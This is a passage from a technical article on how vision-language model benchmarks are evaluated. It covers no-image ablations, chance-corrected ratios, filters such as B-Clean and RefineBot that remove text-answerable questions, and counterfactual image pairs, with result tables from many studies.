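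Sixteen responses are few for judging a single question, especially when guessing often succeeds. If the true success rate is 50% both with and without the image, the with-image sample will still contain more correct answers on about 43% of questions by chance. This mattered little for the graph questions, because the model almost never guessed them correctly. On a yes/no benchmark, an evaluator would need more responses or a statistical allowance for chance. Sampling 16 responses in each condition for 1,000 questions already takes 32,000 model calls.

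Repeated sampling can detect influence that a single pair of answers would miss, such as when the image raises the success rate from 12 in 16 to 16 in 16. But if a model answers the stop sign question correctly all 16 times in both conditions, the difference is zero whether it read the sign or recalled the rule. To tell which it did, an evaluator would have to show it a sign that says something else.

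## Why a low ratio does not show that the model sees well

A model can lose nearly all its accuracy when the images are removed and still be bad at reading them. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* reports averages for eight open models, in which two benchmarks have almost the same generalisation ratio: CountBench, which asks how many objects of some kind a photograph shows, and WorldVQA, which asks questions such as what breed a dog is.

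| Benchmark | With image | No image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 78.6% | 9.5% | 0.12 |
| WorldVQA | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0.11 |

On WorldVQA, the models answered about 93% of the questions wrongly even when given the image. When asked for a dog's breed, for example, a model may have seen the dog clearly without knowing the breed, or it may have missed the features that distinguish the breed. The low ratio shows only that most of the models' few correct answers depended on the image.

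A case like WorldVQA is easy to spot from with-image accuracy. A low ratio with high accuracy is easier to misread, because a model that sees well would also produce it. The model must have got something from the image, but perhaps much less than the question was meant to test.

### Answering from the image without the question

Suppose a question about a photograph of a kitchen asks what is to the left of the sink. The options are a kettle, a toaster, a fruit bowl and a dish rack, and only the kettle appears in the picture. A model that recognises kettles can choose correctly without knowing left from right, or even reading the question. Without the photograph it has to guess, so on a benchmark of such questions its ratio would be about 0.25, or zero after correction for chance.

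Madaan and colleagues looked for this problem in 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran each one under four conditions, swapping in images or questions from other items:

| Condition | Image | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Original | Original |
| Text only | From another item | Original |
| Image only | Original | From another item |
| Random baseline | From another item | From another item |

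If accuracy in the image-only condition is above the random baseline, the image must help the model pick the right option even when the question is irrelevant. In one example, a model identified a symbiotic relationship from a picture although the question was about something else. A majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters, was used to reduce the influence of any one model's quirks.

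Only four of the 23 benchmarks (MME, POPE, COCO and V\*) mostly required both the image and the question. POPE, for example, asks several yes/no questions about each photograph, with a mix of yes and no answers, so the photograph alone doesn't determine the answer. At the other extreme, answers based on the image alone beat the random baseline on MMBench by 41%.

Several benchmarks meant to prevent text shortcuts still had image-only shortcuts, including MMVP and MMStar. Those are the two benchmarks on which the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had corrected ratios close to zero. The ratios are good evidence that the text alone doesn't reveal the answers, but the image and the options may sometimes reveal them without the question.

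Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have inadvertently increased image-only ones. Their results make this plausible but don't establish it, since they mostly compare different benchmarks rather than the same benchmark before and after a revision. Discarding questions that a model can answer from the text could produce such an increase, because questions it can answer from the image alone would then make up a larger share of the remainder.

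The problem also affects newer models and carefully written questions. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, present a benchmark about Polish language and culture. Annotators wrote every question by hand, and they rewrote or removed those that models could answer without the image. They also reviewed multiple-choice questions that models often answered correctly without the question, for example by making the wrong options more plausible. These are the multiple-choice results for four of the models:

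| Model | Full input | No question | No image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% | 53.0% | 4.4% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 47.7% | 24.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma-4-31B (thinking) | 64.1% | 51.8% | 24.1% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 65.9% | 56.0% | 29.1% | 0.44 |

Claude Sonnet 5, with a ratio of 0.07, seems to depend almost completely on the image, but it kept 87% of its accuracy when the researchers removed the question and left the image and the options. Kołos and colleagues suggest that the right option often fits the picture better than the others. Accuracy on their free-form questions, which don't have this weakness, fell to zero without the question.

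None of this proves that the models ignore the question when they have it. As with no-image accuracy, a model may use a shortcut only when it has nothing better. But a high score on these multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a model can find the detail a question asks about.

Images can also contain accidental clues. Some benchmarks test whether models decline questions that can't be answered from the image, and their makers may create such questions by masking part of an image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes classifiers that had to identify unanswerable questions using only a Qwen model's internal representation of the image. On one masked set, from the TUBench benchmark, the classifier separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly. A model that had learnt to spot masks could do well on this set without using the rest of the image, and it would lose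 this advantage if the images were removed.

### Coarse information is often enough

A model may use both the image and the question and still need very little visual detail. The POPE benchmark asks whether a photograph contains a particular object, to catch models that report objects that aren't there. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 POPE questions after deleting a random share of the visual tokens before they reached the language model. Deleting three quarters of the tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%, or roughly nine questions. Two larger models showed no steady decline, and both did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

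(A formula in the paper defines the drop ratio as the share of tokens kept, but the appendix and the description of the results show that it is the share removed.)

The same models depended heavily on having some image, even though deleting three quarters of the tokens hardly mattered. Seven models scored 94–98% on POPE with the photographs and 50–57% with a black image of fixed size, which the paper calls "no image". Six of the seven scored 50% or 51% with the black image, so their corrected ratios are close to zero.

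One reason is that the vision encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens can still carry information about parts of the picture whose own tokens were dropped. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and also blacked out parts of the photographs before encoding. With three quarters of each picture blacked out, the seven models scored 76–81%, a loss of 14 to 19 points. They describe this as qualitatively similar to the token experiment, but the loss is about five times as large. Much of the robustness to token dropping probably comes from redundancy among the tokens, and less from questions that need little visual information.

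A score of about 78% with three quarters of the picture hidden is also less surprising than it sounds. The correct answer is "yes" for 149 of the 300 questions. A model that said "no" whenever it couldn't find the object would get the other 151 right, so it could reach 78% by recognising the object in only about 56% of the "yes" cases. Some objects will extend into the visible quarter, and if that quarter shows part of a kitchen, a refrigerator is likely to be nearby.

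Zhou and colleagues blurred the images in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were indistinguishable, and counted the answers that stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. They point out that seven independent yes/no guesses would all match the original answer less than 1% of the time.

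Independent guessing is the wrong comparison if a model has a default answer. Suppose a model uses the detail in every clear photograph but answers "no" when blurring hides the object. All of its original "no" answers would stay the same after blurring. These would be about half of its answers, and most would be correct because they were based on clear photographs. The RePOPE result therefore shows that the benchmark gives credit for answers that don't change when detail is lost, but not that the model ignored the detail when it was there.

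#### Replacing the image with a caption

Another way to find out how much visual detail a benchmark requires is to replace each image with a written description. Fu and colleagues did this for eight models and nine benchmarks, using captions from InternVL3-14B. In about a third of the 72 combinations, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image. Their Caption Substitution score is:

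Caption Substitution = (with-image accuracy − caption accuracy) / with-image accuracy

A score of zero means nothing is lost when the caption replaces the image, and a negative score means the caption works better. Most of the benchmarks averaged close to zero. On CountBench, where the ratio is only 0.12, the caption worked about as well as the image, presumably because a caption for a picture of several headsets often includes the number of headsets. A low ratio can therefore mean that the model needs only a few facts from the picture, few enough to fit in a paragraph.

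Captions lose some details. In one example, a computer-generated scene contains a small yellow cube partly hidden behind another object. The caption describes a yellow object that "appears cylindrical or rounded". A model correctly identified the cube from the image but called it a cylinder when given the caption. The scene comes from CLEVR, one of the benchmarks on which captions were a comparatively poor substitute for images.

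The figure of one third covers several different situations. On MMMU, models may score well with captions because many questions need neither image nor caption. Some models also seem to handle text better than images. InternVL3.5-30B scored 45.3% on MMMU with the images, and its Caption Substitution of −26.2% implies about 57% with the captions. Another vision model wrote the captions, so they can't have contained more about the picture than the picture itself. InternVL3.5-30B either missed useful information in the images or reasoned worse when given them.

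*How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, an anonymous draft, reports similar results for Qwen3-8B, a text-only model. A small vision-language model described each image without seeing the question. With these descriptions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, rose from 1% to 21%. The small vision-language model scored 40% when it answered directly from the charts, so the general descriptions helped but left out much of the information needed to answer the questions.

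### Needing images is not the same as learning from them

Developers often train a vision-language model further on questions with images and take a higher benchmark score as a sign that it has learnt to see better. An experiment by Ye and colleagues shows why that conclusion may be wrong, even when a sharp drop in the score without the images seems to support it.

They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. In each of 100 training steps, the model produced several answers to each problem in a batch, and the procedure adjusted it to make the correct ones more likely. The vision encoder stayed fixed, so only the language model changed. The researchers varied what accompanied the problems during training:

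- the real diagram
- a caption of the diagram, written without sight of the question
- no image
- a plain grey canvas

They then tested every version on 601 new problems, with and without the diagrams. The table gives averages over three runs. "Share of gain" is a version's improvement when tested with real diagrams, divided by the improvement of the version that was also trained with them.

| Trained with | Tested with diagrams | Share of gain | Tested without | Ratio |
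|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 17.5% | – | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Real diagrams | 41.3% | 100% | 10.4% | 0.25 |
| Captions | 34.6% | 72% | 10.5% | 0.30 |
| No image | 31.2% | 57% | 11.2% | 0.36 |
| Grey canvases | 29.9% | 52% | 10.0% | 0.33 |

Training the model on grey canvases instead of real diagrams produced 52% of the improvement that training on the diagrams did. The model still needed the diagrams at test to show this improvement, and no version gained more than 4.4 points without them.

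The ratio is misleading for the model trained on grey canvases. It fell from 0.39 to 0.33, which an evaluator might interpret as progress in using images. It fell because the model got better at solving problems when it had the diagram, but the training contained no diagrams for it to learn from.

The 7-billion-parameter model benefited even more from training without diagrams. When tested with the diagrams, it scored 23.5% before training, 48.3% after training on real diagrams and 42.8% after training on grey canvases. Training on grey canvases therefore produced 78% of the gain from training on real diagrams (95% interval 64% to 92%). When the researchers replaced the test diagrams with grey canvases, the two trained versions scored 12.5% and 13.1%. These results come from one training run per condition.

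A likely explanation is that a geometry problem requires a model both to read the diagram and to work out the answer. Training without diagrams can improve the second step, but this helps little until the model has a diagram to read. The model had already learnt to process images in its original training, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to see without images.

Part of the gain may also have come from learning to state an answer clearly. Before training, the scoring program could extract an answer from the small model's response to only 497 of the 601 problems. But on those 497, training on grey canvases produced 51% as much gain as training on real diagrams, so clearer answers can't be the whole explanation.

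Ye and colleagues also tested specific visual skills on pairs of graphs that differed in one fact, and gave credit only if the model answered correctly for both graphs. Scores for reading the value of a point marked with an arrow rose by 14.3 points after training on real diagrams and by 13.8 after training on grey canvases. Scores for finding a point by its name rose by only 1.8 points after training on real diagrams and fell by 2.8 after training on grey canvases.

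Longer training on real diagrams made the model worse at finding named points, even as its benchmark score rose. In two runs of 400 steps, in which the vision encoder also changed, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

The result depends on the training questions. Ye and colleagues designed graph questions whose text wouldn't reveal the answers. Each one describes a point, such as the lowest, and asks for its coordinate. Training on these questions with grey canvases in place of the graphs achieved almost nothing. After 30 steps with real graphs, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unusually crowded graphs rose from 42.5% to 74.0%. After the same training with grey canvases, it was 38.5%. When the researchers added captions to the real graphs that often gave the answer away, the model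 gained only 12 points on average, compared with 32 without the captions. Training on images seems to teach a model to read them more carefully when it can't earn the reward any other way.

Developers therefore need both a no-image test and a second version of the model, trained without images, to find out what a training set has taught the model about images. The test shows whether the original model depends on images, and comparing the two versions shows how much of the improvement came from the training images.

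### How strict scoring lowers the ratio

No-image accuracy also depends on how hard it is to get a correct mark without knowing the answer. Kołos and colleagues used three question formats in the same benchmark, and the ratios differ greatly between them:

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-4-31B (thinking) | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
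| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The formats contain different questions, but their different chance levels explain much of the pattern. The multiple-choice ratios are low partly because the scoring is unusually strict. Each question appears once per option, with the options in a different order each time, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly every time. A model guessing at random among four options has a (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%, chance of getting credit, which is close to the paper's random baseline of 0.38%.

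This rule makes the chance level hard to define. A model that always picks the first option will score zero, but one that guesses at random among four answers and keeps its choice wherever that answer appears will score about 25%. GPT-5.4's 24% without images could therefore reflect real clues in the text or merely consistent guessing. Claude Sonnet 5's 4.4% could mean that it guessed less consistently or declined more often. The two models had nearly the same accuracy with the images, so the difference between their ratios is not good evidence that Claude depends more on the images.

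Answers to the free-form questions must also be spelled correctly in Polish, including accents and, where relevant, capital letters. For example, "powstanie warszawskie" is accepted as the name of the Warsaw Uprising, but "Powstanie Warszawskie" is marked wrong. If the same share of otherwise correct answers failed on spelling with and without the images, both accuracies would fall but the ratio would stay the same. The ratio falls only if a larger share fails without the images, which might happen when a sign in the photograph shows the spelling.

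A strict answer format can also produce a low ratio when the model sees poorly. In Ye and colleagues' audit of the untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ratio on MathVerse was 0.85 for multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for free-form ones. Despite the lower ratio, the model answered only 5.5% of the free-form questions correctly with the diagrams and 1.9% without them.

Format can also push no-image accuracy to the other extreme. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice counting test with a fixed layout, which the paper uses to check whether the answer's position gives clues. On another of its tasks, three models scored zero both with and without images, so the ratio is undefined.

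Even a ratio of zero may depend on whether the model's default answer happens to be one that could be correct. When Ye and colleagues replaced their graphs with grey canvases, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "0" to every coordinate question. None of the 14 possible correct answers was 0, so the model scored nothing. A version trained on grey canvases sometimes gave a default answer that could be correct, and it scored 5–6% on the less crowded graphs without seeing them. On the most crowded graphs, the original model's ratio was zero both before and after training on real graphs, although its accuracy with the images rose from 42.5% to 87.5%.

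## Removing questions that can be answered without the image

The main practical use of no-image runs is to clean up benchmarks. Benchmark makers delete questions that models answer correctly without the image, hoping the remaining ones will test vision. But some of those correct answers can be lucky guesses, and a filter that doesn't account for guessing will delete good questions along with bad ones.

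### The filters behind MMStar and MMMU-Pro

Two teams built well-known benchmarks this way in 2024. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* introduces MMStar, which Chen and colleagues built from 22,401 questions in six benchmarks. They gave the questions, without the images, to eight text-only language models and kept only those that no more than two models answered correctly. Three experts then picked 1,500 of the remaining 11,607 questions by hand.

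To make MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues required stronger evidence before deleting a question from MMMU. They ran four text-only models on every question ten times, requiring an answer even if it came with an objection that an image was needed. They deleted a question if at least three of the four models got it right more than five times, then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions. Experts using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 then increased the options per question from four to ten and dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images.

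Luck matters far more in MMStar's filter than in MMMU-Pro's. If eight models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least three would be right on 32% of them, so MMStar's filter would delete about a third of a benchmark even if every question needed its image. It deleted 48%. With independent guesses, MMMU-Pro's filter would delete almost nothing, though it would delete about 5% if each model repeated its first guess all ten times.

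Chen and colleagues also report that language models score close to chance on MMStar, and take this as evidence that its questions need the images. This is partly circular, because the filtering removed questions that eight of these models had answered correctly. Those eight averaged 19.4%, and all scored below the 24.6% expected from random choice, although refusals also lowered some of the scores. The other 14 language models tested are better evidence. None scored above 26.4%, though all had 13 billion parameters or fewer.

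### B-Clean, step by step

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which uses the models under comparison to clean the benchmark:

1. Run every candidate model on the full benchmark without the images, and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Delete every question that at least one candidate answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and on the benchmark's training set, if it has one. Then delete any other questions that this model can answer.
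4. Run the candidates with the images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro on three benchmarks, skipping the optional step. This removed 74–77% of the questions. The table shows each model's accuracy with the images before and after the removal.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
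| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The "before" figures for MMMU-Pro probably come from a harder version of the test. Accuracy fell by 13 to 16 points when measured from the independent leaderboard's four-option scores instead.

Asadi and colleagues note that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks after the cleaning, which they say is consistent with non-visual inference having inflated the original rankings. Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. By then they were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. Another sample of questions could easily reverse differences that small, so the swaps are weak evidence that the original rankings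 were wrong.

### How many questions guessing would delete

Suppose every question in a benchmark needs its image, so that without it the models can only guess. If three models guess independently among k options, the share of questions that at least one gets right is:

share deleted = 1 − (1 − 1/k)³

This is 58% for four options and 49% for five. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a perfect benchmark. Asadi and colleagues prompted the models to select exactly one answer, so the models could be correct by guessing.

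The next table compares these figures with what B-Clean deleted. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) reports that random guessing scores 22.0% because some questions have fewer than five options, so the guessing figure for MicroVQA is 53%. The last column uses each model's actual no-image accuracy and assumes that one model's success on a question is unrelated to the others'.

| Benchmark | Deleted by B-Clean | Three random guessers | Actual accuracies, unrelated successes |
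|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 75% | 58% | 85% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74% | 49% | 82% |
| MicroVQA | 77% | 53% | 79% |

B-Clean deleted 17 to 26 percentage points more of the questions than guessing alone would explain, so some questions can be answered from the text alone, but far fewer than the figure of three quarters suggests.

The models' guesses are unlikely to be fully independent, because models trained on similar text tend to pick the same options. Their correct guesses therefore overlap, and together they delete fewer questions than independent guesses would. If all three always made the same guess, they would delete only 25% of four-option questions. Guessing therefore probably contributes less than 58% and 49%, but the published counts aren't enough to work out how much less.

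On MicroVQA, B-Clean deleted almost as many questions as it would have if the three models' successes were unrelated (last column). If clear clues in the text explained most of the correct answers, the models should have got more of the same questions right. Many of the deletions therefore probably came from luck, or from something only one model had learned. The models' successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks.

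The problem grows with the number of models. Five independent guessers would lead to deleting 76% of four-option questions, and ten would lead to deleting 94%. Ahmed and colleagues found that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of their questions. That is well below 76%, but many of their questions are about scanned documents and are hard to guess, and one model often returned nothing.

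### What the remaining questions are like

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, lower than random guessing would score on the full benchmark, possibly because it kept choosing the wrong answers that the text suggested. B-Clean keeps only the questions that a model answered wrongly without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated those answers would score zero.

The remaining questions also seem to be harder. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly, made up of 37 of the 240 that B-Clean kept and 604 of the 802 it deleted. Without the images, GPT-5.1 had answered 456 of the deleted questions correctly, and only the Gemini models had answered the other 346. At least 148 of GPT-5.1's 604 correct answers must therefore be on those 346 questions. GPT-5.1 had failed both the 346 and the 240 without the images, but with them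 it scored at least 43% on the 346 and only 15% on the 240. Some of the difference may come from clues in the text that GPT-5.1 missed in the no-image run.

Questions with wrong answer keys are also more likely to remain after filtering. If the key is wrong, a model that infers the true answer from the text gets no credit, so the question stays. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and no model ever matches them without the image. Deleting three quarters of the questions would then raise the share of wrong keys to 20%.

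Yuan and colleagues filtered out questions that models could answer from the text, then those that nearly all models answered correctly with the image. Human reviewers confirmed that 1,569 of the 8,831 remaining questions (18%) had wrong answer keys, were ambiguous or were hard to score reliably. The deleted questions did not go through the same review, so it is unclear how much the filters raised this share.

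B-Clean also reduces each candidate's no-image accuracy to zero, and therefore its generalisation ratio. This would happen even if the models had guessed every answer, so it isn't evidence that the remaining questions need the images. If the same models guessed again, they would get some of the remaining questions right.

### A filter works best against the models that built it

A model that was not used in the cleaning has an advantage, because the benchmark still contains questions it can answer from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that B-Clean scores are relative, and that readers should not compare them with the scores of models outside the cleaning.

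*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how large this advantage can be. The study applies the same kind of filter to 11,990 text-only, four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, hiding the question instead of an image. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the options, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov deleted the questions it answered correctly at least five times. Without the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

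After a correction for models' tendency to favour certain positions, only four of 18 models beat chance by more than about three points, all of them strong recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. More capable models evidently find clues that Haiku missed.

The same thing seems to have happened to MMMU-Pro, since models newer than those used to filter its questions still score well above chance without the images.

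### Better ways to filter

#### Asking more than once

The simplest repair is to ask each question several times and set a threshold for correct answers that guessing rarely reaches. A random guesser has only a 2.7% chance of answering a four-option question correctly at least five times in eight. With that threshold, filtering with three independent guessers would delete 8% of a perfect benchmark instead of 58%. The options should be shuffled each time, because otherwise a model that always picks the first option will be right all eight times whenever the correct answer comes first.

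However, a high threshold misses questions whose text gives only partial clues. If a model can answer a question correctly half the time from the text alone, the question has a 64% chance of surviving the five-in-eight rule.

Yuan and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from five models without showing them the image, and deleted the questions that the models usually answered correctly. This filter and their later ones removed 69% of the questions and lowered the average score of 27 models by 20 points. But the ranking changed little, with 21 of the models moving by at most one place and the top three staying the same.

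#### Filtering with other models

Evaluators can also filter with models that are not in the comparison. Filtering then doesn't force the tested models' no-image scores to zero, so testing them without images on the filtered set is informative again. Ovcharov's results suggest that the filtering models should be at least as capable as the models under test, and that a benchmark needs filtering again when stronger models appear.

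#### Rewriting instead of deleting

Rewriting a question keeps its image and topic in the benchmark. This matters when experts spent half an hour or more on each question, as in MicroVQA. When Burgess and colleagues had a language model turn the experts' questions into multiple-choice ones, GPT-4o scored 93% without the images. Many of the wrong options were vague, or a model could rule them out using general knowledge of biology.

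They therefore built a program called RefineBot. One language model answers a question and describes how it reached the answer. A second rewrites the question and its options so that this strategy no longer works, and a third checks that the meaning is still the same. The process repeats until the first model answers wrongly, the check fails or the program reaches a set limit. The experts then reviewed every question.

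RefineBot reduced the accuracy of seven models by 35–41% in relative terms. GPT-4o, which did much of the rewriting, had the largest drop (from 79.7% to 46.8%), and OpenAI's o1, which RefineBot did not use, had the smallest (from 81.6% to 52.8%). Burgess and colleagues conclude that the method is slightly biased against the models it uses. The bias is not consistent, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which RefineBot used, lost slightly less than Pixtral-Large, which it did not use.

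Rewriting did not solve the problem permanently. GPT-5.1 later scored 43.8% on MicroVQA without the images, about twice the chance level. Rewriting can also overcorrect. When Ovcharov tried rewriting the wrong options in the judges' exam, accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, well below chance. That creates a new clue, because a model can beat chance by avoiding the option that looks most plausible.

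#### Comparing with random deletion

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a check that B-Clean lacks. It compares each filtered benchmark with versions of the original that had the same number of questions deleted at random. If the filter works, it should increase the image gain more than random deletion does.

Removing these questions raised the image gain on VSI-Bench, which asks about the size and position of things in videos of rooms. The researchers wrote rules to delete questions with predictable answers, such as the size of a dishwasher, and removed 54% of the benchmark. For a model trained on similar questions, no-image accuracy fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and the image gain rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they deleted questions at random instead, the gain averaged 12.4 points. On MMMU, where they deleted 100 questions with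 a more automatic method, the gain rose only from 6.7 to 7.5 points, within the range that random deletion produced.

The VSI-Bench filter also changed what the benchmark tests. It removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues warn that deleting questions can make the answers to remaining questions predictable, and recommend testing the filtered benchmark again before release.

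### Using a filter to test an explanation

Filtering can also test whether one model's advantage over another comes only from questions that don't need the image. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *X-REASONER* to compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B with X-Reasoner, a version they had trained further on text alone, mostly mathematics and science problems. X-Reasoner did better on benchmarks with images, although its extra training had included none. An obvious explanation was that it had become better at answering from the text.

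To check, they gave both models the questions without the images, collected three answers per question from each, and removed the questions that the models consistently solved. This deleted only 15% of MMMU-Pro, compared with B-Clean's 75%. X-Reasoner was still more accurate with the images on what remained of all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions kept | Original model | X-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
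| MMMU | 592 of 900 | 39.3% | 41.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,471 of 1,730 | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| MathVista | 743 of 1,000 | 57.9% | 60.6% |
| MathVision | 2,592 of 3,040 | 18.6% | 21.8% |
| MMStar | 1,241 of 1,500 | 56.6% | 59.0% |

X-Reasoner's lead shrank after the filtering, from 6.2 points to 2.7 on MathVista and from 4.3 to 3.0 on MMMU-Pro. Some of its lead on the full benchmarks therefore probably came from questions that the models could answer from the text. Some of the remaining lead could also come from the text, because the filter kept questions that a model solved without the image in two attempts out of three.

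Liu and colleagues conclude that X-Reasoner's multimodal reasoning is authentic. Their result suggests that better reasoning helps on questions that need the image, as it did when Ye and colleagues trained a model on geometry problems with grey canvases. It doesn't show that X-Reasoner's visual perception is better than the original model's.

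## Tests that change the image instead of removing it

If an evaluator changes the word on the stop sign in the photograph to "SLOW", a model that reads the sign should change its answer, while one that relies on a learned association between red octagonal signs and the word "STOP" will keep the old answer. The model receives an image in both runs, so refusals and default answers to blank input affect the result less than they affect the generalisation ratio.

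### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two images with the same question, differing in one fact that changes the correct answer. Ye and colleagues generate theirs with a program. In one pair, each image is a graph with eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. In the first image, that point, K8, lies at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second, K8 is still the lowest point and the rest of the graph is the same, but K8 lies at (6, −1), so the answer is 6.

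Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model answers correctly both times. Let C₁ be 1 if the answer for the first image is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let C₂ be the same for the second image. Then:

pair accuracy = average of C₁ × C₂ over all pairs

A model that ignores the image and always gives the same output for the same input will answer both versions alike, as with the paired photographs in VQA v2. The correct answer is −1 for the first graph and 6 for the second, so no single answer is right for both. At least one of the two factors is therefore zero in every pair, and pair accuracy is exactly zero, however strong the model's language prior.

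This makes a chance correction unnecessary as long as the model's answers don't vary at random. A model that tossed a coin to choose between −1 and 6 each time would get 25% of the pairs right.

Removing the images can lower accuracy much more on tests built from image pairs than on ordinary benchmarks. Without images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on free-form questions from ViRL39K, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both scored zero without images on 600 pairs of graphs, where the task was to give the coordinates of a named point.

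Pairs of photographs work in the same way. *Beyond Correct Answers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 48 pairs in which a claim such as "the cup is left of the bowl" is true of one photograph and false of the other. The models judged 78.56% of the claims correctly on average. When a grey canvas replaced each photograph, they scored exactly 50%, because they gave the same answer for both members of a pair, which was right for one and wrong for the other. Their generalisation ratio would be 0.64, although without the photographs they could not get both members of any pair right.

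Accuracy on single images doesn't determine pair accuracy. If single-image accuracy is a, pair accuracy can be anywhere from 2a − 1 to a, so a model that scores 78.56% on single images could score between 57% and 79% on pairs. At the lower end, the model gives the same answer to both photographs in 43% of the pairs, which suggests that it missed the difference. At the upper end, it gets both wrong in 21% of the pairs, so it noticed the difference but confused left and right. Evaluators should therefore report both pair accuracy and how often each kind of error occurs.

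It matters that the question stays fixed while the image changes. Ma and colleagues also did the reverse, asking about two opposing claims for the same photograph. A model that ignores the image can judge both claims correctly by luck or from general knowledge, so its pair accuracy need not be zero. The results can still help identify the kind of error a model makes. When the researchers added a hint that swapped the roles of the two objects, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected both claims in 49 of 96 cases, up from 19, but it never got both backwards. The hint mostly made the model reject true claims rather than mistake left for right.

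#### Where pairs fall short

A low pair accuracy can mean that the model did not use the image or that it used the image but misread it. Ye and colleagues separate some of the possible causes by giving the model more help in identifying the point a question is about. They describe the point only as the lowest, name it as K8, or name it and mark it with an arrow. On graphs with 20 points, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered 42.5% of the questions correctly with only the description, 62.0% with the name and 61.0% with the name and arrow. Much of its difficulty was in working out which point the question referred to.

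Edits can also introduce new clues. Ye and colleagues required that simple classifiers fail to tell the two versions of a scene apart, that models score zero without the image, and that captions written without seeing the question not reveal the answer. They generated graphs of three sizes for their final test, and only the 20-point graphs met all the requirements. Such checks are much harder with photographs. The paired photographs in VQA v2 are natural, but they differ in many ways besides the fact the question asks about, so a model might use those other differences to tell them apart.

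An evaluator has almost complete control over computer-generated graphs but can learn little from them about how a model handles an X-ray or a street scene. Ye and colleagues name natural images as the next test of their approach.

### Editing the object in question

Evaluators can also start from an existing benchmark and edit the part of each image that the question is about. Lan and colleagues did this with POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes", meaning that the object in question was in the photograph. They used other models to find the object and trace its outline, then blacked out the object, blacked out a rectangle around it, or had Gemini 3 replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model tested still answered "yes".

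| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The figures for blacked-out objects are hard to interpret. A black shape with the outline of a refrigerator, between a cooker and a sink, is good evidence that the kitchen has a refrigerator. The models answered "yes" less often when a rectangle hid the outline, but they could still infer the object from its surroundings, and a careful person might also answer "yes".

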